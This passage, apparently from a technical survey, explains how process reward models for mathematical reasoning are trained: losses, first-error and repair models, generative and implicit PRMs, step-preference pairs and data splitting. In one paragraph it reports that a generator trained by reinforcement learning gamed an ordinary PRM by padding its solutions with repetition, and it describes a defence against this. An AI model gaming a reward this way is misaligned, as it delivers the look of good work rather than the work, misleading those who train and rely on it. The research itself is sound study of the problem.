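| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | −log 0.80 = 0.223 |

The mean loss is 0.098, and most of it comes from step 3, whose score is still too high. If the PRM had missed the error and scored step 3 at 0.90, the mean loss would be 0.79. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. This also makes wrong labels harmful, because the more confidently the PRM scores a mislabelled step correctly, the harder training pushes it towards the wrong answer.

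For graded targets, such as soft Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues use the mean squared error instead:

L = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − qₜ)²

If seven of eight continuations succeed after step 1, six after step 2 and one after step 3, the targets are 0.875, 0.75 and 0.125. With the same scores, the squared errors are 0.011, 0.040 and 0.006, with a mean of 0.019. Step 2 now gets the largest correction, because a score of 0.95 is too high for a step from which a quarter of the continuations fail. The squared error of one step can't exceed 1, so a single bad label does less damage.

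### Modelling the position of the first error

Cross-entropy adds up a separate term for each step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* criticises this loss for ignoring the dependencies between steps. The PRM takes the earlier steps as input, but nothing in the loss makes its scores consistent. It may score step 3 at 0.20 and step 4 at 0.90, even though a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however many steps follow.

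A first-error model gives the scores a stricter meaning. It treats h(t) = 1 − qₜ as the probability that step t is wrong if all earlier steps are right. The probability that the first error is at step j then has the same form as in Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised method, but without the logarithms:

p(j) = h(j) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(j − 1))

The probability that a solution of T steps has no error is the product of all its scores:

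S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Suppose the PRM scores step 4 of the flawed solution at 0.60. The probabilities of a first error at steps 1 to 4 are then 0.020, 0.049, 0.745 and 0.074, and the probability of no error is 0.112. The five probabilities add up to 1.

Training maximises the probability of the labelled position. In the example, the loss is −log 0.745 = 0.295, which equals the sum of the three cross-entropy terms in the table. So for labelled errors, the first-error loss that Gadetsky and colleagues give is the masked classification loss without the averaging. The advantage of the first-error loss is in how developers can use the scores afterwards.

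Step scores can be used to locate the first error in a solution. Suppose the first two steps score 0.60 and 0.40, where each score is the probability that a step is correct if all earlier steps are. A rule that flags the first step scoring below 0.5 picks step 2. But the first error is more likely to be at step 1, with probability 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, than at step 2, with probability 0.60 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.36.

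The model also connects the steps to the final answer through S(T). In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train on both the steps and the final answer, and call the method conditional reward modelling. The loss is −log S(T) for a solution with the right answer and −log(1 − S(T)) − log p(z) for one with a wrong answer, where z is the labelled position of the first error.

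They trained several reward models on the Math-Shepherd data and compared them on 500 MATH problems. When choosing among 128 solutions from a small Qwen generator, their model got 56.6% right and an ordinary PRM got 54.6%. In beam search with a larger generator and 100 samples, the two models got 64.1% and 60.1%. The larger gain in beam search makes sense, because the search has to compare partial solutions that have little in common, and S(t) means the same thing for all of them.

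The difference was even larger in reinforcement learning, where the trained generators solved 77.8% and 71.6% of the problems. The generator trained with the ordinary PRM learned to write long, repetitive solutions. Conditional reward modelling gives each step a reward of log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive, so padding a solution can't raise its total reward. This probably explains part of the method's resistance to reward hacking.

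The method's first loss term treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is right. This is a weakness because two mistakes can cancel out, and training then raises the scores of both.

### Letting a solution recover

In a first-error model, S(t) can fall but never rise. That suits short textbook solutions, but newer language models often notice a mistake and correct it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore have the PRM predict two probabilities for each step. The break probability αₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning. The repair probability βₜ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then:

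gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

The calculation starts from g₀ = 1. Suppose the break probabilities for the first three steps of the flawed solution are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80, and the repair probabilities are zero. Then g₃ = 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.186, the same value as in the first-error model. Now suppose the fourth step replaces the equation with 5x = 6x − 14, and has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.90. Then g₄ = 0.186 × 0.95 + 0.814 × 0.90 = 0.91.

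Gan and colleagues applied cross-entropy to gₜ wherever a step had a label, and to the last value, g_T, when they knew only whether the solution succeeded. Since g_T depends on every break and repair probability before it, an outcome label also trains the model's predictions for earlier steps. They took step labels from a random 20% of PRM800K, and each batch contained three times as many solutions with outcome labels as with step labels.

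Allowing for repair helps modestly. On ProcessBench their PRM scored 65.8, compared with 64.5 when they fixed the repair probability at zero. In beam search, accuracy averaged over two problem sets was 72.2% with repair and 68.9% without it. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so the model has to learn about repair mostly from final outcomes. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba released, which had many more step labels, scored higher on ProcessBench, at 73.5.

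### Supervising the type of error

A "wrong" label marks a step as incorrect without identifying the error for the PRM. Pala and colleagues distinguish math errors, such as faulty algebra, from consistency errors, which contradict the problem or an earlier step. The equation 5x = 6x − 7 is a math error. Writing the denominator as 3x + 7 would be a consistency error, because the wording in the problem is "7 less".

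PathFinder-PRM reads each step twice. On the first pass, it predicts whether the step is free of each of two types of error. These predictions become part of its input for the second pass, when it predicts whether the step is correct overall.

Most of the training data comes from PRM800K. Positive steps pass on both error types and on overall correctness, while neutral steps pass on both error types but fail on overall correctness. The team used a 32-billion-parameter language model to label the negative steps and discarded those in which it detected nothing wrong.

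Trained on PRM800K alone, PathFinder-PRM has an average first-error F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier. (Pala and colleagues report an average of 58.5 for the classifier, but its four scores average 56.5.) With 55,000 more training solutions from a Monte Carlo dataset, PathFinder-PRM reaches 69.5.

The error types themselves may explain little of the improvement. On PRMBench, a benchmark of subtler mistakes such as circular reasoning, the full model scored 67.7. It scored 67.3 with the two error types merged, and 64.9 when it predicted everything in a single pass. Judging errors before overall correctness therefore mattered more than distinguishing their types. Some of the improvement on ProcessBench may also come from the different treatment of neutral steps and from the larger model's judgements.

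### PRMs that write out a check

A classifier judges a step in one pass, without writing out its reasoning, whereas a generative PRM writes an analysis of the step and then a verdict. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues call these stages "think" and "judge". For step 3 of the flawed solution, a generative PRM might write that 2(3x − 7) is 6x − 14, not 6x − 7, and then answer "No". The step's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" after the analysis. Because sampled analyses differ, developers can sample several and average the scores.

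This method resembles LLM-as-a-judge, but the judge is trained. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows why training helps. The untrained reasoning models tested as judges often solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points.

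Their remedy, ThinkPRM, requires few labels. A reasoning model writes checks of PRM800K solutions, and they keep a check only if it is reasonably short, has the right format and agrees with the human label on every step. They then fine-tune a model on the remaining checks. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) use similar filters.

| PRM | Model that wrote the checks | Labels used for filtering | Training data |
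| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | Human (PRM800K) | 1,000 checks with about 8,000 step labels |
| R-PRM | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Human (PRM800K) | 289,000 checks and 269,000 preference samples |
| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | Monte Carlo labels that agree with a judge | 23,000 examples |

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a classifier built from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM scored up to eight F1 points higher on ProcessBench. Fine-tuning the largest version of ThinkPRM took 4.5 hours on one GPU. Fine-tuning the smallest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, raised its F1 by more than 70 points. Much of that gain must come from learning to finish a check and give a usable verdict, rather than from better mathematics.

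R-PRM adds a second round of training, using preferences that favour checks with the right verdict. The model's average F1 rose from 65.2 after the first round to 70.4 after the second. The second round mainly made the model stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors it located rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 75.5% to 65.6%.

GenPRM writes and runs a short Python program to test each step, then uses the output to judge the step. Its Monte Carlo labels count a step as correct only if the success rate of continuations after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A step that lowers the rate from 80% to 50% is therefore labelled wrong, even though half the continuations after it still succeed. This rule gave an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels.

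Zhao and colleagues also provide the clearest comparison between checking each step in writing and predicting its label directly. Trained on the same 23,000 examples, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 when it predicted only a label token, 75.2 when it wrote one check per step, and 80.5 when it averaged eight checks per step. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. A version trained on analyses without programs scored 78.8 with eight checks, whereas one trained only on programs scored 69.6.

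Small training sets can take a lot of work to build. GenPRM sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem, ran 32 to 128 continuations from each step and discarded about half of the candidates. The model also learned from checks by QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 as a judge on ProcessBench, so GenPRM is partly a smaller copy of a better judge. By contrast, the Llama model that wrote R-PRM's checks scores only 58.0 as a judge, so filtering by human labels must have added something that Llama model lacked.

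Generative PRMs take much more compute to run than classifiers, which read a solution once and generate no text. ThinkPRM generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution, so ranking 64 solutions takes 64,000 to 320,000 tokens. R-PRM samples ten checks per step by default, or 80 for a solution with eight steps. Zhao and colleagues found that with a small token budget, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM, which was worth using only with a large budget.

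### Step scores from outcome labels

The simplest way to train without step labels is to copy the outcome label to every step. *FreePRM* (2025) starts from these copied labels. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, it adds a third option, a "buffer", to which the model can assign probability when a step's label looks doubtful.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid labelling steps at all. They train an ORM in a form that can be divided into step scores afterwards, which makes it an implicit PRM. It uses two language models: one in training, π, and a frozen reference model, π₀. The reward for a whole solution y is:

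r(y) = β log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here β is a constant, set to 0.05. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the outcome label and σ(r(y)), which is treated as the probability that the final answer is right. The model thus learns to assign higher probability than the reference model to successful solutions and lower probability to failed ones.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward splits exactly into steps. The score of step t is:

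rₜ = β Σ log [π(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)/π₀(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

The sum runs over the tokens yᵢ in step t, and all the probabilities also depend on the problem. Suppose the tokens of 5x = 6x − 7 have a total log-probability of −12 under the trained model and −4 under the reference model. The step's score is then 0.05 × (−12 + 4) = −0.4.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores is a kind of value estimate. If Qₜ is the sum of the scores up to step t, then:

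Qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

E is the average over all the reference model's possible completions of the solution. The identity follows from the definition of the reward, which makes exp(r(y)/β) equal to π(y)/π₀(y). Weighting each completion by its probability under π₀ cancels the π₀ terms for the completion, and the completions' probabilities under π sum to 1. This leaves only the ratio for the prefix, and its logarithm times β is Qₜ. The model therefore computes, without sampling, an average that Monte Carlo labelling estimates from continuations. However, the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the model's own outcome reward, not that either is accurate.

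The method saves much of the labelling. Yuan and colleagues used eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, and they estimated that collecting Math-Shepherd-style labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Adding such step labels to their training did not improve the results further. Scoring takes twice the computation because both models have to process the solution, but they could drop the reference model with little or no loss in performance when the starting model had already been trained on preferences.

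Implicit PRMs choose among finished solutions about as well as other PRMs. When Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs each pick one of eight solutions, average accuracy on three problem sets ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, and two implicit PRMs got 60.0% and 60.1%. Implicit PRMs are much worse at finding errors. Zhao and colleagues list two with F1 scores of about 31 on ProcessBench. An implicit PRM also did worse than the ordinary PRM in Zhang, Shan and colleagues' beam search with 100 samples, reaching 52.6% compared with 60.1%.

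### Matching the method to the labels

With hundreds of thousands of reliable step labels, a plain classifier is a sensible default. Zhang and colleagues' released PRM, which is such a classifier, scores 73.5, close to GenPRM with one check per step, and takes far less compute to run. Cross-entropy is the appropriate loss for binary labels, and squared error for graded ones.

When only a few thousand human labels are available, fine-tuning a reasoning model on filtered checks makes better use of them. This requires a strong model to write the checks used for training, and enough computing power for the PRM to generate new checks each time it scores a solution.

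Many developers have a few step labels and many final answers, and methods that link steps to outcomes suit them best. Zhang, Shan and colleagues varied the share of their data for which the model learned the error's position, and measured accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions. Accuracy was 38.2% with no positions, 47.6% with positions for a tenth of the data, 55.0% with half and 56.6% with all. The first tenth accounted for about half of the total gain.

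Gan and colleagues found that adding step labels to outcome labels helped their model locate errors but barely helped it choose among finished solutions. In locating errors, the model scored 58.3 on ProcessBench with step labels alone, 56.2 with outcome labels alone and 65.8 with both. In choosing among finished solutions, it scored 74.2% with outcome labels alone and 74.4% with both. Developers who have only final answers may therefore need no step labels if they want a PRM to rank finished solutions, but they need at least some if they want it to locate errors.

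## Training on preferences between alternative steps

Developers can also train a PRM on comparisons, so that it learns which of two possible next steps is better rather than whether a single step is right or wrong. This suits a search program, which repeatedly has to choose among candidate next steps. But scores learned this way may not be comparable between steps that follow different prefixes.

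### Building the pairs

A step preference pair is two alternative next steps after the same prefix, with one marked as better. To build pairs, a program has the generator write several next steps for each prefix. It estimates each step's value from how often continuations from that step reach the right answer, then pairs steps whose values clearly differ.

In the fraction problem, the prefix might end with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Suppose the generator proposes 5x = 6x − 14, 5x = 2(3x − 7) and 5x = 6x − 7, with estimated values of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10. The first and third steps make a useful pair. The first and second are both correct, and the 0.05 difference in their values is probably noise.

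Requiring a clear gap removes most of this noise. Suppose two steps each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the program runs eight continuations from each. The two success counts will differ about 80% of the time, so a program that kept every difference would record many false preferences. But the estimated values will differ by more than 0.7 only about 0.4% of the time.

Methods also differ in how many pairs they keep. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) pairs the highest-value and lowest-value candidates at each depth of a search tree, which gives one pair per step. Keeping every possible pair gives far more (six candidates form 15 pairs), but many of these are nearly identical. *MASPRM* (2025), a PRM for systems of several language models working together, therefore uses at most eight pairs from each tree. Its candidates included formatting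 variants of the same action, and the model would learn little from comparing those.

### Collecting pairs by tree search

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, collected their pairs by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many alternatives but concentrates on the promising ones. They split each step into a thought, which describes in words what to do next, and an equation that carries it out. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the thoughts as a teacher and did the calculations as a student. In the fraction problem, a thought might be "cross-multiply to remove the fractions", and the equation would be 5x = 6x − 14.

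As in OmegaPRM, the partial solutions form a tree with the problem at its root. A node's children are the possible next steps. Each iteration has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program moves from node to child until it reaches one that it has not yet explored. At each node it picks the child with the highest rating, using the formula below.
2. **Expansion.** The generator writes six candidate thoughts and works out the equation for each. The six results become new nodes.
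3. **Rollout.** The generator continues from a new node until it reaches a final answer or the depth limit of eight. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
4. **Back-propagation.** The program adds the result to the counts of every node on the path back to the root.

The rating for selection is:

c/N + w √(log N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of visits to the child, c is how many of them ended in a right answer, and N₀ is the number of visits to its parent. Ma and colleagues set w to 1. The first term is larger for children with a higher success rate, and the second is larger for children that the program has rarely tried. If the parent has 100 visits, a child with 48 successes in 60 visits scores 0.80 + 0.28 = 1.08, while a child with two successes in five visits scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36. The program visits the second child next, because five visits are too few to rule it out.

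Ma and colleagues ran 500 iterations on each problem and kept only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the better step in every pair had a value above 0.7 and the worse one a value below 0.3. This makes the preferences reliable, but it also limits which problems contribute. If the best step leads to the right answer only 60% of the time, that prefix yields no pairs. An easy problem on which every candidate succeeds yields no pairs either. The training data therefore probably contains few of the subtle differences that matter on hard problems.

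### The Bradley–Terry loss

The PRM reads each of the two steps separately, together with the shared prefix, and gives each a score. The usual loss for such pairs comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The model sets the probability that one step is better than another to σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the same function that turns a scalar head's output into a probability. The loss is:

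L = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Suppose a partly trained PRM gives 5x = 6x − 14 a score of 1.2 and 5x = 6x − 7 a score of −0.3. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the scores were the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.70. If both steps had the same score, the loss would be log 2 = 0.69, which is the loss from guessing.

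Training raises the better score and lowers the worse one by equal amounts. The gradient for each score has magnitude 1 − σ(r_better − r_worse), or 0.18 in the example, so pairs that the PRM already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. This basic form of the loss uses only the order of the two steps, so a pair with values of 0.95 and 0.05 trains the PRM in the same way as one with values of 0.80 and 0.05.

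### Scores without a common zero

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. This creates an ambiguity. Let r(p, s) be the score of step s after prefix p, and let c(p) be any quantity that depends only on the prefix. Replace every score with r(p, s) + c(p). For a pair of steps a and b after the same prefix, the new difference is:

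[r(p, a) + c(p)] − [r(p, b) + c(p)] = r(p, a) − r(p, b)

The added term c(p) cancels, so the loss is the same for every choice of c(p). Training on such pairs can't determine whether the two alternative third steps in the fraction problem should score 1.2 and −0.3 or 4.2 and 2.7. The problem is part of the prefix, so c(p) can also differ from one problem to another.

This makes a fixed threshold unreliable. A developer might flag every step that scores below zero. With the first pair of scores, this rule correctly passes 5x = 6x − 14 and flags 5x = 6x − 7. With the second pair, it passes both, although the PRM still ranks the correct step higher. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't help, because σ(2.7) is 0.94, which makes the wrong step look very likely to be correct.

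Multiplying step scores can fail for the same reason. The correct and flawed solutions share their first two steps, so those scores cancel when a program compares the products. The third steps also share a prefix, and their scores of 1.2 and −0.3 become 0.77 and 0.43. But the fourth steps follow different prefixes, which may have different offsets. If the fourth step scores 0 in the correct solution and 3 in the flawed one, these scores become 0.50 and 0.95. The flawed solution then has the higher product for the last two steps, 0.41 against 0.38, even though the PRM ranked the third steps correctly. Adding the scores or taking the lowest one has the same weakness.

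The offset doesn't affect the choice of the best next step after a single prefix, because all the candidates share it. Greedy search makes only this kind of comparison, since it keeps one partial solution. Beam search also has to compare steps that follow different partial solutions, and their offsets may differ.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* that a scorer trained only on preferences may be unable to compare "cousin nodes", which are steps at the same depth with different prefixes. They trained a scorer with a pairwise loss, which depends only on score differences, and a squared-error loss, which fits each score to an estimated value. On GaoKao2023, a set of problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, keeping three partial solutions instead of one raised this scorer's accuracy slightly, from 54.6% to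 55.3%. Without the squared-error loss, the same change lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 45.7%.

The ambiguity isn't always harmful. The loss allows arbitrary offsets, but a single network scores every prefix and may give similar prefixes similar offsets. In Ma and colleagues' search with ten candidates per step, keeping three partial solutions instead of one raised accuracy from 85.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 40.1% to 40.2% on MATH. Developers therefore have to check whether their PRM's scores are comparable. If they aren't, adding a loss on individual values, as Chen and colleagues did, puts them on a common scale.

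### When comparisons help

The cancellation that causes this ambiguity can also be an advantage. A good step and a mediocre one might have values of 0.95 and 0.80 on an easy problem, but 0.20 and 0.05 on a hard one. A PRM trained to predict these values has to learn how hard each problem is, which may take up much of its capacity, whereas one trained on pairs has to learn only what makes one step better than the other.

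In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off mathematically. They write the expected reward as f(x, a) + b(x), where x is the context, a is the response and b(x) is an arbitrary term that depends only on x. For step scoring, x is the prefix and a is the next step. If the model can't represent b(x), fitting rewards one at a time can distort its estimate of f. Fitting reward differences between responses to the same context removes b(x).

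They prove error bounds for both methods, using squared error on reward differences as the pairwise loss. When the set of candidate functions is finite, the pairwise bound does not include the error caused by b(x). For linear models, neither method is always better. Comparisons contain little information if the responses to one context rarely differ in the respect that matters, but the pointwise method can still learn from differences between contexts because it uses absolute rewards. In their simulations, the pointwise method did better when b(x) was zero and informative comparisons were rare, but the pairwise method became the better one as b(x) grew.

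They also tested how well both methods chose among 1,000 responses to each of 200 unseen prompts, which included mathematics, code and general requests. They measured regret, the difference in reward between the best response and the chosen one. Pairwise training reliably reduced regret once each training prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by between 9.7% and 24.0%, depending on which reward model supplied the labels. Step preference data usually has far fewer alternatives per prefix, such as the six in Ma and colleagues' search.

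The evidence for reasoning steps is weaker. Lee, Kim and colleagues cite the 2025 system rStar-Math, whose developers found that training on step preferences gave better mathematical accuracy than fitting the underlying values directly. In their own small test, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained step scorers on competition problems and used them to guide a tree search on 100 other problems. With a linear scorer, accuracy was 16% when trained on preference pairs and 15% when trained on values. With a small neural network, it was 13% and 10%. The differences are only one and three problems, too small to show which method is better.

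### Ranking the steps within one solution

Collecting pairs of alternative steps requires extra sampling at every prefix. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* avoids this by ranking the steps of a single solution against each other, so its PRM, the process Q-value model (PQM), can train on ordinary step labels.

The ranking orders steps by Q = log[v/(1 − v)], the log-odds of a step's value v. The value before a step is the average of the values after each possible next step, weighted by probability. Suppose the generator has a 90% chance of writing a correct next step and a 10% chance of writing a wrong one, and that it then succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. The value beforehand is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it slightly, to 0.8, because one opportunity for error has passed, while a wrong step lowers it sharply,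 to 0.1.

Applying this reasoning to every step gives an order for the whole solution. Each correct step should score higher than the one before, and each wrong step should score lower than the one before. The starting value, Q₀, lies between the two groups and much closer to the correct steps. For the flawed fraction solution, with errors from step 3 onwards, the order is:

Q₄ < Q₃ ≪ Q₀ < Q₁ < Q₂

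The theorem assumes an ideal generator that usually continues correctly from a correct prefix. An unreliable generator might not follow this order, because even a correct step can lead to a calculation it often gets wrong. In the paper's test of this order, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continued 256 solutions 32 times from every step. The estimated success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

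PQM's loss has one term for the starting value and one for each correct step. The term for the step at position t among the correct steps is:

−log [exp(Qₜ) / (A + B)]

A is the sum of exp(Q) over the starting value and all correct steps through step t. B is the sum of exp(Q + ζ) over all wrong steps, where ζ is a margin that makes wrong steps count for more. The loss is the sum of the terms divided by the number of correct steps. It is small when each correct step scores above the earlier ones and every wrong step scores far below all the correct ones.

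With ζ = 4 and scores of 1, 2, −5 and −6 for the four steps of the flawed solution, the three terms are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.45, and the loss is 0.65. If the PRM misses the error and scores step 3 at 1 instead of −5, the loss rises to 6.05.

PQM fixes Q₀ at zero, so adding the same number to the score of every step in a solution changes the loss, which it would not do with Bradley–Terry scores. In theory, zero then separates right steps from wrong ones in every problem. The scores are still not true success probabilities, because the real starting value is higher for an easy problem than for a hard one.

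The boundary is also imprecise in practice. For the solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 that an ordinary PRM marked down only gradually, PQM scored the three correct steps −0.31, −0.05 and −0.07, and the first wrong step −5.45. The drop is clear, but a threshold of zero would also flag all three correct steps, so developers still have to choose a threshold themselves.

The paper compared PQM with an ordinary cross-entropy PRM trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. For each of 500 MATH problems, both models chose from up to 128 solutions. The table gives accuracy with 128 solutions per problem.

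| Generator | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The largest gain, 11.6 points, is partly due to a poor result for the cross-entropy PRM, whose accuracy with the Llama generator fell from 43.6% with eight solutions to 39.8% with 128. With the other two generators, PQM gained two to three points at the larger margin and lost one to two at the smaller. The best margin therefore depends on the generator, and choosing it from test results would exaggerate the benefit.

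In a separate comparison with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 44.6% with a margin of 4 to 36.4% with no margin. Ranking the wrong steps among themselves also lowered accuracy, from 44.6% to 40.2%. All steps after the first error are automatically marked wrong in the training data, so the order of those steps is less reliable than the theorem assumes.

### Using step pairs to train the generator

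Some methods use the same kind of pairs to train the generator instead of a separate PRM. Most build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which increases the probability of preferred text and decreases that of rejected text. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the implicit reward β log(π/π₀), the same log-ratio of two language models that implicit PRMs use. These methods train the generator to write better solutions, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about how well it scores steps.

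Ordinary DPO compares whole solutions, so it penalises the correct opening steps of a flawed solution. Step-DPO, a 2024 method, compares a correct and an incorrect next step after the same correct prefix. In the fraction problem, it would raise the probability of 5x = 6x − 14 and lower that of 5x = 6x − 7, without penalising the first two steps. *SPPD* (2025) also trains on preferences between steps and adds a margin based on the steps' values.

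Chen and colleagues' method, step-level value preference optimisation (SVPO), trains a generator together with a scorer called a value head, which is a single extra layer on top of the generator. After initial training on estimated values, SVPO combines three losses: a DPO loss on step pairs, a loss that makes the value head score the better step higher by a set margin, and a penalty when the generator's implicit reward and the value head give different gaps between the two steps. Without search, the generator solved 59.5% of MATH problems, compared with 57.1% for DPO on whole solutions. Using the value head to choose each step raised this to 64.4%.

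For SVPO, Chen and colleagues measured how often the generator's implicit reward and the value head ranked step pairs correctly. The implicit reward did very well on training pairs but poorly on pairs from test problems, a clear sign of overfitting. The value head was more stable, even when they trained it only on preferences.

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) again uses pairs of whole solutions, but weights their steps using a PRM. Higher-scoring steps get more weight in the preferred solution, and lower-scoring steps get more in the rejected one, where each weight is proportional to exp(−γr), with r the step's score and γ = 0.5. If the steps of the flawed fraction solution score 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60, their weights are 0.21, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.26. The error in the third step is penalized most, but the first two steps, which are correct, still receive 43% of the total weight.

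Xu and colleagues train the PRM in this method by labeling every step with the correctness of the final answer, rather than by using step pairs. They compared Full-Step-DPO with Step-DPO on four generators. On MATH, Full-Step-DPO improved accuracy by 1.5 to 2.4 points, while the effect of Step-DPO ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.2. On two harder problem sets outside the training data, Full-Step-DPO improved seven of the eight results and Step-DPO improved two.

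### What the reward models respond to

Ma and colleagues used their step pairs to test which parts of a solution a reward model needs. They trained four versions on different inputs:

- Full context: all the thoughts and equations so far.
- Equations only: all the equations so far, without the thoughts.
- Newest equation only: the latest equation, without anything before it.
- Next thought: all the earlier thoughts and equations plus the next thought, but not the equation that carries it out.

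They tested each version by greedy search, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five candidates for each step and the reward model picked one. Without a reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 78.5% of GSM8K test problems and 31.2% of MATH test problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points for reward models built on two base models.

| Input | DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
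| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 7.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Equations only | 7.4 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Newest equation only | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Next thought | 0.9 | −0.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Removing the thoughts made almost no difference. Equations alone did slightly better in two of the four comparisons and slightly worse in the other two. Ma and colleagues repeated the test 20 times and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. Any advantage of including the thoughts must be small here, though this doesn't prove that the two inputs are equally good.

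The reward models also learned to check an equation against earlier ones. Giving them all the equations added two to four points over giving them only the newest one. In the fraction problem, for example, a model can find the error in 5x = 6x − 7 only by comparing it with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Yet on MATH with the DeepSeek model, the newest equation alone gave about three-quarters of the gain. Some of that must come from catching arithmetic mistakes within a line, and the rest may come from more superficial signs, such as whether an equation looks like part of a typical correct solution.

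A preference for short solutions may be one such sign. Ma and colleagues noticed that their reward models tended to favour shorter solutions, although they had not included length in the preferences. They attribute this to the tree search returning too rarely to branches that had already done well (insufficient exploitation), but they did not test this explanation.

They concluded from the poor results for next thoughts that these models have difficulty judging logic expressed in words. The way they built the pairs suggests another explanation. Two candidates can contain the same thought, "cross-multiply to remove the fractions", while one continues with 5x = 6x − 14 and the other with 5x = 6x − 7. If these form a pair, the thought model receives identical inputs with opposite labels and can't learn anything from them. More generally, it can't detect a calculation error that comes after the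 text it is given. The failure was also not complete, since the Qwen2 version gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, about as much as from the newest equation alone.

The entire test used greedy search, which compares only steps that follow the same prefix. It therefore measures what pairwise training teaches best, and gives little evidence of whether the scores could locate the first error in a solution or rank finished solutions.

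The training pairs all came from one generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reflect its mistakes. The equations-only model also raised the accuracy of the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 90.4% to 93.0% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 54.1% on MATH. This is encouraging, but the two generators belong to the same family and received the same instructions, which kept calculations out of the thoughts. Other generators often mix words and symbols, so removing the words automatically might lose part of the argument.

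Training and test problems also came from the same two collections, GSM8K and MATH. A generator can write the solutions to GSM8K problems and most MATH problems largely as equations. In a proof or a counting argument, the crucial step may be a sentence such as "these cases do not overlap", which a model given only equations would not receive.

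## Splitting the data and controlling overfitting

A PRM can score its training solutions almost perfectly and still misjudge solutions to new problems. To detect this, developers hold out some problems and must keep all solutions and steps for each problem on the same side of the split. It is easy to let a problem end up on both sides, because step-labelled datasets have dozens of labels per problem and some popular test sets share problems with popular training sets.

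### Why the split has to be by problem

Splitting a PRM dataset by randomly assigning rows can put steps from the same solution in both the training and test sets, because each row is often one prefix with a label for its last step. If step 3 of the flawed fraction solution lands in the test set and step 4 in the training set, the training data will contain the text of step 3, since the prefix ending at step 4 includes it.

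Training labels can determine a test label when steps from the same solution are in both sets. If every step after the first error is labeled wrong, a "right" label on step 3 means steps 1 and 2 are also right, and a "wrong" label means step 4 is also wrong.

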